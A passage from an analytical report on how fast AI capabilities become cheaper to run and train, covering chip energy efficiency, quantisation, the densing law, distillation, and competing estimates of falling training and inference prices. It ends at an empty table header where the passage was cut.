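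Growth was uneven around this average. Performance per dollar rose by 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, while most buyers were still choosing the H100 and its close relatives, then roughly doubled each year as spending moved to Blackwell. A trend fitted in mid-2024 would have put the next doubling 12 years away. A steady g therefore describes hardware poorly over the one or two years that matter for most forecasts of diffusion, although it may be adequate over a decade. *InferenceMAX™* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) also describes hardware as improving in yearly jumps, while serving software improves continuously.

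Both of Epoch's trends use peak arithmetic speed, which a chip never reaches while it waits for data from memory. Chung and colleagues compared actual energy per token on the H100 and the B200, with the same limit on the delay between tokens. The B200 used less energy in 63 of 72 comparisons, and the median saving was 35%. Individual results ranged from 82% less energy to 53% more, because several H100s sharing a model sometimes used less energy than one or two B200s when users needed fast responses.

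A 35% saving means 1.54 times as many tokens per joule. The H100 and the first Blackwell chips reached the market about two years apart, so the gain is about 24% a year, well below Epoch's 40%. One pair of chips isn't enough to refute a trend Epoch fitted to many, but the comparison is closer to what users get and suggests that peak figures overstate progress in ordinary serving.

Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, produced 6.6 tokens per joule on a B200 when it handled 512 chat requests at once. On hard science questions, with longer answers and room for only 128 requests at once, it produced 3.2. These figures count only the graphics chip's energy. Based on arithmetic alone, a chip that could sustain the H100's peak of 1.4 trillion operations per joule would produce about 22 tokens per joule with this model. The B200 is newer than the H100, but even under a full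 load it achieved less than a third of that theoretical figure, partly because it also had to process the prompts.

Chung and colleagues didn't test the GB300, a later Blackwell model that, by Epoch's count, accounted for just over half of the spending on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025.

If chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, the energy needed for a fixed amount of arithmetic takes almost 14 years to fall a hundredfold, and at 24% a year it takes 21. Saad-Falcon and colleagues' results for accuracy per joule implied two or three years for the same fall. Their hardware factor of 5.9 is far above either chip trend, probably because of the particular machines they paired. If the energy needed to run a given capability does fall a hundredfold within a few years, better chips can explain only a small part of the drop.

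### Fewer bits per number

Manufacturers' own figures show much faster progress. Nvidia reports that Blackwell delivers ten times the throughput per megawatt of Hopper, the H100's generation, on mixture-of-experts models. It credits part of the gain to a four-bit number format that Blackwell supports in hardware.

A chip's peak speed usually doubles when the number of bits halves, because arithmetic on shorter numbers needs simpler circuits. In Nvidia's comparison, the 4-bit format could therefore account for a factor of 2 if the Hopper machines ran at 8 bits, or a factor of 4 if they ran at 16. Other improvements, including faster links between chips and better software, would then account for the remaining factor of 5 or 2.5. Epoch's trends exclude gains from shorter numbers. The energy trend compares all chips at 16 bits, and the price trend multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits,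 so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score.

In real use, halving the bits saves much less than half the energy. Chung and colleagues compared eight-bit and 16-bit versions of the same models:

| Requests at a time | Comparisons in which eight bits used less energy | Median change in energy with eight bits |
|---|---|---|
| 8–16 | 0 of 7 | +30% |
| 17–64 | 6 of 13 | +1% |
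| 65–256 | 11 of 12 | −11% |

With small batches, the eight-bit versions use more energy because converting and rescaling numbers takes more energy than the smaller parameters save. This is surprising, since a chip that spends most of its energy fetching parameters should gain the most from shrinking them. In *Understanding Efficiency*, Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2026) similarly found that lower precision saved energy on the H100 only when arithmetic was the limiting factor.

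Better software could remove some of this overhead, for example by merging the conversion into the multiplication, so the table may soon be out of date. The table also leaves out memory, and a home user may need the shorter format just to load the model, even if each token then takes slightly more energy.

### Gains from software alone

Serving software groups requests to run together, places each user's record in memory and divides large models among chips. To measure its progress, researchers have to change the software while keeping the model and hardware fixed. The ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Energy Improvements Over Time* (2026) announced such a comparison in February, covering a year of software improvements.

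Most other studies compare optimised and unoptimised software at a single date. *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations* (2025), for instance, found that optimisations cut energy use by up to 73% from an unoptimised baseline, a factor of 3.7. An operator can make that gain only once. If most large providers already use these methods, the figure shows how much a newcomer that doesn't use them could save, and it can't be used as a yearly rate of improvement.

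Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, estimate that improvements in models, serving and hardware could together cut energy per query by a factor of 8 to 20. Mytton, in *Energy use of AI inference*, breaks down this range by source. In the cautious case, hardware and data centres contribute a factor of 1.5, serving 2, and models 2.5 to 3. In the optimistic case, the factors are 2, 2.5 and 4. In both cases, models contribute the most, followed by serving. These are estimates of what operators could achieve, assuming answer quality does not fall.

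Software gains can spread quickly when the software is free. Chung and colleagues and Luo and colleagues both used vLLM, a free serving program, and anyone with an open-weight model can get the same improvements on the day they are released. But many of these improvements work by packing more requests into a batch, which does little for someone running a single request. Energy per token can therefore fall in a data centre while barely changing on a laptop.

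### The electricity bill and the power limit

Electricity is a fairly small part of the cost of running an AI chip. Epoch AI puts the price of an H100 in 2025 at 26,000 dollars, and IntuitionLabs gives its rated power as 700 watts. IntuitionLabs also reports that an average data centre draws 1.54 units of electricity for every unit that reaches its computers, with the rest going mainly on cooling. At full power all year, one H100 would account for

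0.7 kW × 8,760 hours × 1.54 ≈ 9,400 kWh

At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about 940 dollars. If the owner spreads the purchase price over five years, the chip costs 5,200 dollars a year, so electricity makes up about 15% of the total. The share is 8% at 5 cents and 27% at 20 cents. Google's data centres draw 1.09 units of electricity for each unit delivered to the computing equipment, which would lower the share at 10 cents from 15% to 11%.

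This estimate is rough. Chips generating tokens often draw much less than their rated power, as the H200 did. But the graphics cards used only 55 to 59% of the electricity in Luo and colleagues' server, and the estimate leaves out the power and price of the other parts. Still, with electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, halving the energy per token would save the owner only about 8% of the cost if nothing else changed, so a buyer who looked only at the electricity bill would have little reason to care about efficiency.

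Efficiency matters far more when power is scarce. Chung and colleagues point out that many AI data centres can't get more electricity, since new power sources take years to build. Tokens per joule is the same quantity as tokens per second per watt, so it determines how much such a site can produce. A site with a one-megawatt connection can power about 930 H100s by the figures above, ignoring the rest of each server. Doubling its tokens per joule would double its output from the same connection. Without that gain, doubling output would take another $24 million of H100s and another megawatt, which may not be available at any price. *Position* (2026) argues that researchers should report joules per token, and that the limit on inference can move from chips to power and cooling.

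Laptops and phones have a similar limit, because the battery and the cooling allow only so many watts. The fastest a device can write tokens is

tokens per second = available power / energy per token

Suppose a device can spare 10 watts. If fetching the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 bits takes 1.7 joules per token, the device can write at most six tokens a second. At four bits it fetches a quarter as much data and could write up to 24, if converting the numbers took no energy. The 1.7 joules figure comes from the A100, but the estimate should be about right for small devices. Karfakis and colleagues put the energy of reading a bit from the low-power memory used in phones at 5.0 picojoules, close to the 4.6 for the A100's memory.

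Energy efficiency therefore directly affects diffusion, but only for some machines. It can determine whether a phone runs a given model at a usable speed. A desktop computer plugged into the wall has more than enough power, and is usually limited by memory instead.

### Physical limits

Chips still have a lot of room to improve before they reach the physical limit on energy efficiency, but that limit doesn't help forecast the next ten years. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, a minimum known as Landauer's limit. The A100 uses 0.70 picojoules per operation, more than 200 million times as much. But one 16-bit operation involves many bits, and real circuits need far more energy than Landauer's limit to switch reliably, so the practical minimum is much higher and hard to determine.

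The energy needed to move data is a nearer obstacle. Bringing a bit from the A100's memory to where the chip can use it takes 13.1 picojoules, according to Karfakis and colleagues. The memory itself accounts for only 4.6 of these, and the other 8.5 are overhead on the chip. Better memory alone could therefore cut the total by at most about a third. For larger savings, designers would also have to shorten the path, for example by stacking memory on top of the processor. There is less room left to shorten number formats. Going from 16 bits to four halves the size of a parameter twice, and developers can halve it only twice more before they reach a single bit.

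## Smaller models with the same ability

If better chips explain only a small part of the fall in the cost of a capability, most of the rest must come from changes to the models. Developers keep finding ways to get the same score from a smaller model, which can use less computation per token, less memory or both. But smaller models sometimes give longer answers, which can cancel the saving.

### Six ways to shrink a model

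The simplest way is to train a small model on more text. Xiao and colleagues describe a model's prediction error, or loss, as

loss = a / N^α + b / D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. A developer can reduce N and compensate by raising D, until the first term alone exceeds the target. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens cost as much to train as 7 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens. The smaller model does a tenth of the work per token when it runs. It will probably be a little worse, because the first split is close to the best one for that training budget. The developer can often make up the difference by training for even longer, which costs more once and saves money whenever anyone uses the model. Meta's first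 Llama models, from February 2023, learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, and Llama 3 learned from 15 trillion.

Better training text also helps, though it is hard to say how much. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a comparison in which the computation needed to reach a given performance differed by no more than a factor of three across most older web datasets. The makers of one newer dataset claimed a tenfold gain.

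Distillation replaces some of that text with a stronger model's answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives scores for DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller models that learned from its outputs:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
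| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

R1 stores 671 billion parameters but uses only some of them for each token, while the students use all of theirs. The largest student therefore needs about a twentieth of R1's memory but nearly as much computation per token. How small a student can be and still perform well depends on the task. The 7-billion-parameter student scored almost as high as R1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, but a third lower on GPQA's science questions. The smallest scored only slightly better on GPQA than it would have by guessing among the four options.

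Developers produce reasoning models through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning improved models about as much as ten times the computation in pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns from text. If developers increase parameters and data equally, ten times the computation means √10, or about 3.2, times as many parameters. By this rough estimate, a reasoning model can match a conventional one about three times its size. It saves energy only if it writes less than about three times as many tokens as the larger model, and Yang and Armour found that switching reasoning on multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average. Reasoning thus looks more like a way to save memory than energy, which suits a home user whose machine has plenty of power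 but little memory.

Mixture-of-experts designs reduce a model's active parameters, but not its total parameters or the size of its record of the conversation. Developers shrink that record separately by changing the attention layers, which use it to process new text. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) puts Kimi K3's record at 22.9 gibibytes for a million tokens, about a thirteenth of what the much smaller Llama-3.1-70B would need. This reduction matters most for agents because their records keep growing.

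Quantisation reduces the number of bits per parameter, but it may reach a limit before one bit. According to research reviewed in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), models can store roughly 2 to 3.6 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A file can't hold more bits of information than its length in bits, so if the higher figure is right, a model that has filled its capacity must lose facts when compressed to three bits per parameter, whatever the method.

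The table shows how each method changes what a model needs to reach a given score.

| Method | Active parameters | Total parameters | Bits per parameter | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More training text | Fewer | Fewer | Same | Same |
| Better text | Fewer | Fewer | Same | Same |
| Distillation | Fewer | Fewer | Same | More, if the teacher reasons at length |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | Fewer | Fewer | Same | Many more |
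| Mixture of experts | Fewer | Same or more | Same | Same |
| Quantisation | Same | Same | Fewer | About the same |

### The densing law

Xiao and colleagues combined most of these gains into one number, capability density. They trained six small reference models, with 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters, and used them to estimate how benchmark scores rise with size. For any other model, they then calculated how large a reference model would have to be to get the same score after training on a trillion tokens:

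capability density = size of the equivalent reference model / actual size

A model's density is the size of a reference model with the same score divided by the model's own size, so a 4-billion-parameter model that matches a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. Llama-1 had a density below 0.1 in February 2023, and the densest models of 2024 reached about 3. Across 29 open models and five benchmarks of knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, a trend Xiao and colleagues call the densing law. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, the version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* covers 51 models up to April 2025 and reports a doubling time of 3.5 months. At that rate, the size needed for a given score falls about 11-fold a year.

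Better chips add little to this. Xiao and colleagues assume that the computing power available at a fixed price doubles every 2.1 years. Including that growth shortens the doubling time from about 100 days to 88.

The law is weaker support for a forecast than its regularity suggests. The largest reference model has 0.8 billion parameters, so estimating the density of a 70-billion-parameter model means extrapolating to nearly a hundred times that size. Density also rises when a developer trains a model on more text, because the calculation assumes the reference model was trained on a trillion tokens. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the growth in density to more and better data. The law therefore describes the compute needed to run a finished model and leaves out the extra compute needed to train it for longer.

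It also leaves out the number of tokens the models write in their answers. The study covers base models, which haven't had the extra training that turns them into assistants. Xiao and colleagues suggest replacing parameters with the computation used during inference, which would account for answer length.

Shrinking an existing model rarely raised its density. Xiao and colleagues examined several models that developers had distilled from larger ones, in some cases after pruning, which removes the less important parts of a network. Only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its larger original. The researchers suspect that the others had too little training after compression.

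### Rare facts need space

Li tested whether the law applies to factual knowledge. Reasoning may reduce to a shorter procedure that a small model can learn, but nobody can work out from general principles that Taiwan's National Pingtung University of Education dates from 1940. A model has to store that fact or look it up. Li wrote 1,400 questions about such facts, from the well known to the very obscure, and compared the scores of 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026.

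A tenfold increase in size raised the score by about 15 percentage points, so a doubling raised it by about 4.5. If density doubled every 3.5 months for facts too, models of a fixed size should have gained 1.3 points a month. They gained 0.13 points a month (95% interval −0.04 to 0.33), which is consistent with no progress. On GPQA Diamond, which requires much more reasoning, models of a fixed size gained about 2 points a month.

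Benjamin and Lawrence reran the code behind an earlier version of Li's paper and reported serious faults in a forum post. About 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and the code didn't score models the way the paper described. Correcting both faults cut the paper's size estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, so its estimates for closed models deserve little trust. But the flat trend in factual recall held in every check, including one that used separate baselines for each developer.

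Benjamin and Lawrence object to Li's claim to have falsified the densing law because they think the law was never meant to cover factual recall. Their reading is slightly generous to the law, since one of its five benchmarks is MMLU, which Xiao and colleagues themselves describe as knowledge-intensive. The evidence supports the law for reasoning but counts strongly against it for rare facts.

For mixture-of-experts models, Li found that total parameters predict factual knowledge better than active parameters. An ability that depends on many obscure facts may therefore still require a machine with a lot of memory, even as the energy per token falls. A search tool could supply the facts instead, if the user has one and the facts are online.

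### How fast training gets cheaper

Someone who wants to make a model, and not just run one, needs to know how quickly the computation for training falls. Ho and colleagues estimate that the training computation for a given capability score falls about sixfold a year, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that

capability = k × log(training computation) + b

where k is the benefit from more computation and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from 12 Llama models in three families, since Meta used one recipe at several sizes within each family. Among the most capable models, b then rose by 0.297 a year, while k averaged 0.168. The computation needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

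The estimate depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models alone give a fourfold fall and the Llama 3.1 models a twentyfold one, and the full range runs from no improvement to a 50-fold one. The estimate also excludes distilled models, because their final training run doesn't include the computation that went into the teacher.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, estimates a much faster decline. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* takes a series of scores on Artificial Analysis's index and finds, for each score, the least training computation that any model, including distilled ones, had used to reach it by each date. That amount fell by twofold to about 30,000-fold a year, depending on the score, with a weighted average of about 60-fold and a median of 16-fold.

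The largest figures are high partly because the first model to reach a score was inefficient. Grok 3, for example, was the first model in the data to reach one of the scores, and it used an enormous amount of computation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score with far less about a week later, too soon for better algorithms to explain the difference. The median is less sensitive to such cases, so 16-fold is the safer of the two numbers. MIRI's forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

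MIRI also compares two models from the same Chinese developer, Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training computation, which is equivalent to a roughly 40-fold reduction per year. About 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters are active. Yet it cost more to use than the older model, because its price per token was similar and its answers were much longer.

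### The case for slower progress

In experiments, Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements one at a time from a small modern model and measured how much more computation it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the type of network that was standard before language models adopted today's transformer design. Epoch AI and its collaborators had earlier estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

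Scale explains much of the difference. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it reached about 350-fold by 2023. They can account for a total gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year, when they add a better balance between parameters and data and some smaller improvements. This is a long extrapolation, because their largest model had only 29 million parameters.

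If they are right, a falling cost at the frontier is a poor guide to the cost for a small developer. At a budget of 10¹⁶ operations, they estimate a gain of only about 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade. The measured rate also depends on the baseline. A series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but shows no yearly improvement relative to ordinary transformers, because its advantage over them stays at twofold.

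*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) builds on this work. Byrnes, who says he has no experience training language models, argues that improvements to the core algorithm have raised efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year. This excludes the transformer itself and a correction to how developers scaled it. Engineering improvements can be large but are limited, because a chip can't be more than 100% busy. He attributes much of the remaining progress to better data and distillation.

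Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, a 600-fold fall in seven years. He suggests that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, learning algorithms for 5, engineering for 2.5 and better data for 8. The split is a guess, but the total is reliable enough to be useful. The cost fell about 2.5-fold a year, or 1.9-fold without the hardware, far below 16-fold. However, GPT-2 is very weak by current standards, and few developers have had a reason to reach its level cheaply.

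Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a similarly low figure of 1.6-fold a year when training data and model size both stay fixed.

### Why the estimates disagree

| Estimate | What it measures | Fall per year | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Training computation for catching up, including distillation | 16- to 60-fold | 1.1–1.7 years |
| Xiao and colleagues, published version | Parameters for a given benchmark score | 11-fold | 1.9 years |
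| Ho and colleagues | Training computation among leading models, without distillation | 6-fold | 2.6 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Training computation at growing budgets, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 6.2 years |
| Gundlach | Progress with data and model size fixed | 1.6-fold | 9.8 years |
| Byrnes | Core algorithm only, since 2018 | 1.3-fold | 18 years |

Much of this spread arises because the estimates measure different things. The first developer to reach a capability has to discover what works, and may use far more computation than necessary. Followers know the goal is possible, can copy published methods and can train on the leader's outputs. Diffusion is about followers, so MIRI's approach fits it best, even though its numbers are noisy. In their low estimates, Gundlach and Byrnes deliberately leave out data and distillation, two of the main ways followers catch up.

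But MIRI counts only the cost of training. It uses each reasoning model's score at its highest effort and ignores the extra tokens this requires, so some of the apparent saving is a cost that the developer has passed on to the user. Inference improves at its own rate, which *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates from prices to be about threefold a year. Byrnes points out that the similarity to some well-known estimates for training is a coincidence. He thinks distillation into ever better small models explains most of the fall in inference costs.

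Benchmarks probably make catching up look faster than it is, because a follower can match a leader's score before it matches the leader's general ability. Developers can tune newer models for tests that earlier developers had never seen, and some test questions leak into training data. MIRI acknowledges that its index favours recent models because it includes tool-use tasks, which hardly anyone was training models to do two years earlier.

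The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2- to 6-fold a year for efficiency gains, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a policy paper on how long governments can rely on limits to training computation, cites estimates from 3- to 60-fold. Because these estimates vary so widely, a forecast of when a small group could train a given model can be off by years, even before accounting for the group's access to chips or money.

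### Catching up by learning from the leader

Distillation lets a follower benefit from computation that the leader paid for. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computation in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. *Keeping up with the GPTs* examines whether greater efficiency could make up for a tenfold gap.

Epoch AI doubts that the follower can do it by inventing better algorithms, because richer companies can run more experiments and hire more of the top researchers. Copying their ideas helps, but they can copy the follower's ideas too, and the follower still needs perhaps three months for a new training run after learning of a method. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, favours the follower more clearly. Training other models to reason like R1 took only about 4 billion tokens of its output, and MiniMax may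 have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs.

The computation saved by distillation varies greatly by task. Epoch AI found that models distilled from R1 needed several times less pre-training computation to reach a given GPQA score, and hundreds of times less or better to reach a given MATH score. Broader evidence suggests smaller gains. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training method. OpenAI's small models come close to their larger versions in some comparisons, but do worse on tests of knowledge. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, for example. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap several times over but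 doesn't close it.

Epoch AI doesn't convert this into months, but a rough calculation is possible. Suppose a follower's training computation grows fivefold a year, the rate that the *International AI Safety Report* gives for the largest models, and its algorithms improve sixfold a year. Its effective computation then grows 30-fold a year, and it makes up a tenfold gap in

12 × log(10) / log(30) ≈ 8 months

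If distillation saves a factor of three, the remaining gap takes about 4 months to close, and if it saves a factor of five, about 2.4 months. Distillation would then shorten the lag by four to six months. The real effect may be smaller, because the follower must wait for the leader to release its model, then collect the model's answers and train on them. To measure the effect accurately, researchers would need to compare followers that differ only in whether they distil, which companies rarely disclose.

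Outsiders can use Li's questions to look for distillation. Models developed independently almost never give the same wrong answer about an obscure fact, so a large number of shared mistakes suggests a common source. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 shared 36 to 50% of its mistakes with each of several other companies' models, which is consistent with training on a mixture of their outputs. Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5-pro gave the same wrong answer to about a third of the 22 obscure questions that both got wrong, but 22 questions are too few to show that Moonshot distilled from OpenAI. Some of the shared answers counted as mistakes may also be reasonable answers to the ambiguous questions that Benjamin and Lawrence found.

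Distillation has limits that better algorithms don't. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities. Developers still need their own reinforcement learning to produce models that reason well across many kinds of task. The leader can also withhold its best model or sell it only to selected customers. Followers would then lose access to its answers and fall further behind, even if chips and algorithms kept improving at the same rate.

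## What prices show, and what they hide

Developers of closed models usually keep the size and energy use of their models secret, but anyone who sells access has to set a price. Prices are therefore available for both the closed model that first had an ability and the models that matched it later, unlike energy measurements. Price at fixed performance is the lowest price a buyer can pay for a given benchmark score on a given date. Published estimates of how fast it falls range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year, mainly because researchers price different things. Even a perfect estimate would measure only what sellers charge, which can change while energy use stays the same.

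### From the price of a token to the price of a score

Providers charge one price per million tokens a model reads and a higher price per million it writes. Researchers usually blend the two, counting three input tokens for every output token. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that list prices fell 600-fold, from $60 per million tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. That is about fourfold a year, but the two products are very different, since Gemini 2.0 Flash outperforms even GPT-4 on most benchmarks.

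To hold quality fixed, researchers pick a score, find all the models that reach it and record the lowest price among them at each date. They then fit a straight line to the logarithm of those prices, and its slope gives the yearly fall. In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025), Epoch AI did this for six benchmarks covering knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and chat. These are the record low prices for matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, the set of graduate-level science questions:

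| Model | Date | Price per million tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 | 33% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $15.00 | 50% |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | $6.00 | 36% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | $0.50 | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | $0.13 | 39% |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | $0.12 | 53% |

The price fell 312-fold in 21 months, or 27-fold a year. Epoch's fitted line gives a steeper 40-fold a year. Neither rate describes any particular period well, because most of the fall came between November 2023 and May 2024, and the price barely moved over the next seven months. The score is also a low threshold, since guessing among the four options gets 25%.

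Across the scores Epoch examined, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. They fell slowest for scores at the level of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from early 2023, and fastest for GPT-4o's 53% on GPQA Diamond, where the price dropped from $7.50 per million tokens in May 2024 to $0.12 in December. The 900-fold figure is a yearly rate extrapolated from only four prices over seven months, one for each model that set a price record. Epoch doubted that the fastest falls would last.

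### Counting the whole run

Token prices, like energy per token, leave out how many tokens a model writes per answer. *The Price of Progress*, by Gundlach and three colleagues at MIT, therefore estimates the price of running a whole benchmark. The team collected token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 from archived pages of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, using each model's cheapest provider. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's tests. The three benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. GPQA Diamond had the most data, with 138 prices for 93 models, and SWE-bench Verified had the least, with 21 prices for 19 models.

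The researchers then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

log(price of run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

t is the time in years, and logit(score) is log(score / (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. β₂ measures how the price changes over time for models with the same score. For example, a β₂ of −1.67 means the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, every year.

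The main estimates use only "best-value" models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The brackets give 90% confidence intervals.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall, best-value models | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | 3.8-fold (2.1 to 6.8) |
| Mock AIME | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) | 7.0-fold (3.7 to 13.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32) | 1.6-fold (0.4 to 6.9) |

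The paper estimates that best-value prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year, though the data for SWE-bench Verified are too sparse to rule out no fall. Prices across all models fell more slowly, probably because many developers prioritised other goals, such as speed, over reaching a given score as cheaply as possible.

The rate also depends on the score. When the researchers grouped models by GPQA Diamond score and tracked the lowest prices in each group, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest-scoring group and only 1.7-fold in the lowest-scoring one.

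### Why the two studies disagree

The MIT team gives three reasons for getting lower rates than Epoch. Epoch measured the price per token rather than the price of a whole run, so it missed the effect of answers getting longer. Its data also started earlier and may have captured unusually fast changes in a young market. Finally, it used about a tenth as many models per benchmark.

The difference in period helps explain the 40-fold figure for GPT-4's score, since most of that fall had happened by May 2024, a month after the MIT data begin. It doesn't explain the 900-fold figure, because the MIT data cover all seven of those months. The small number of models is a better explanation for that figure.

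Prices can fall quickly even when the cost of whole runs is counted. WeirdML is a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model writes code and revises it after feedback. The cost per task of reaching a given score, counting every token, halved about every two months between mid-2023 and mid-2025, or 64-fold a year. Matching GPT-4's score cost about 60 cents per task in June 2023 and 0.14 cents two years later with the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B. The halving time ranges from 1.7 to 2.4 months depending on the fit. On Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises with a shorter price history, it ranges from 1.0 to 2.4 months. The WeirdML calculation applies mid-2025 prices to older models, which is reasonable for closed models but less so for open ones, whose hosts may have charged more in the past.

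Much of the remaining disagreement probably comes from how long ago a model first reached each score. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a newer Epoch AI study, puts the average price fall since 2023 at 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. The study compares options such as different reasoning settings and limits on output length to find the cheapest way to reach each score. According to 爱范儿's *AI智力进入大降价时代* (2026) ("AI intelligence enters the age of big price cuts"), the study also found that the price falls much faster just after a model first reaches a score, by 66% a quarter, or about 75-fold a year, and that the decline slows after two years.

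*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example of how fast prices can fall early on. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about $0.0004 per question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the fall at roughly 725-fold, or more than 80-fold a year.

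Some of this early fall comes from the method, as in MIRI's estimates for training computation. The first model to reach a score sets the starting price, even if it is very inefficient or its developer charges a lot for being first. The early falls are still real for someone forecasting when a new ability will become affordable, and using the average rate would make that forecast too late. A hundredfold fall takes 13 months at 75-fold a year, compared with 21 or 22 months at the average rate of 13-fold.

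Cheaper chips explain only a small part of this. Epoch estimates that the performance of AI chips per dollar grows by 49% a year, which on a logarithmic scale would account for about a sixth of a 13-fold fall.

### A price index for the whole market

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that prices fell far more slowly. Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models and estimated the capability of those with benchmark scores, using a method similar to the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Zhu then regressed price on capability to estimate how price changed at constant quality, a measure economists call a hedonic index. From January 2025 to July 2026, this index fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%.

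Most of the difference comes from which models each analysis includes. Zhu's index follows the whole range of models on sale, including expensive ones, while Roodman follows only the cheapest at each score. Roodman's approach suits the study of diffusion better, because one cheap model is enough to make an ability affordable. Zhu's main index also measures the price of tokens, not of completed tasks. Zhu's data don't establish any fall in the price of completed tasks, but they rely on token counts from a single date and cover only 14 of the 87 models that set cost records in Epoch's data, so they can't confirm or refute the 13-fold figure.

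The timing of the falls in Zhu's index is a bigger problem for forecasters, because a price that drops only when a new model appears gives no advance warning of that model. Prices of existing models barely moved. Half of the total decline came in February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the index, and in September 2025, when smaller versions of GPT-5 did. From January to July 2026, the index didn't fall at all.

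Leaked test questions may also exaggerate the price decline. Zhu found signs of leakage in six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the capability scale. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, but it cut the estimated decline by roughly half under two of three statistical methods. If newer models have seen the questions, a cheap model's high score is partly due to memorization, and its buyer gets less ability than the score suggests. 爱范儿 reports that Epoch gives a similar warning about its own estimates.

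The estimates imply very different waiting times:

| Estimate | What it prices | Fall per year | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
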